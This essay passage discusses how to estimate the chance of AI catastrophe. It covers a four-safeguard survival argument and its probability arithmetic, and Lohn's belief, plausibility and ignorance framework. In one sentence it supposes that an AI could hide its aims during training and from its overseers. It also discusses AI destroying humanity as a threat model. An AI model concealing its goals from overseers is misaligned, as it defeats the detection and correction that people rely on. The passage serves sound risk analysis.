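Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use this procedure but concentrate on how humanity might survive. Their argument for disaster has two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will destroy humanity if it does. They describe four ways in which one of these could fail:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
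- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

Disaster happens only if all four safeguards fail, and each one's chance of failing is conditional on the earlier ones having failed. If each chance is 50 per cent, the probability of disaster is about 6 per cent. If each is 90 per cent, it is about 66 per cent. To keep the risk below 1 per cent, four equally reliable safeguards would each have to work more than 68 per cent of the time, although a single safeguard that worked more than 99 per cent of the time would be enough.

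Cappelen and colleagues argue that this approach puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk, since they have to explain how humanity would survive. The arithmetic makes optimists' assumptions easier to see, but it doesn't establish who has the burden of proof. The safeguards may also fail together, because an AI that hides its aims well enough to get through training might also hide them from its overseers.

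### Separating probability from ignorance

People also differ in how far they trust long arguments. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) discusses a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25 per cent, while a sceptical group put it at 0.1 per cent. The worried group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Lohn thinks a single probability does not show where such groups disagree.

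He illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. A natural estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, the share of the seen sides that have one. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls Belief is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two is due to ignorance about the three unseen sides.

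An expert can describe a risk with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn calculates the implied probability as C / (C + N). The sceptics' 0.1 per cent could come from C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, and the worried group's 25 per cent from C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. The two groups would then agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is, but disagree on how strong the case against it is and how much is unknown. Lohn does not claim that they meant this, because nobody asked them the extra question that would reveal it.

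The method also has problems. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe. If they don't know whether the rest points towards or against catastrophe, their combined Belief is 32 per cent. If they are certain that the rest counts against it, their combined Belief is 3 or 4 per cent, depending on which of two standard rules one uses. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxical results, and that experts may be no better at estimating Belief than probability.

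Applying the method to the invented calculation above shows how much uncertainty a single probability can leave out. Suppose someone has no idea how often bold theories succeed, and treats that class's weight of 0.4 as ignorance. Belief in unintended aims is then 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36, and Plausibility is 0.36 + 0.4 = 0.76. Lohn's formula converts this to a probability of 0.6, compared with 0.40 before, because it leaves out the ignorance. That is justified only if the unknown cases resemble the known ones, which Stanford's objection gives a reason to doubt. Reporting the whole range is more honest, but a government would still have to choose whether to prepare for the low end or the high one.
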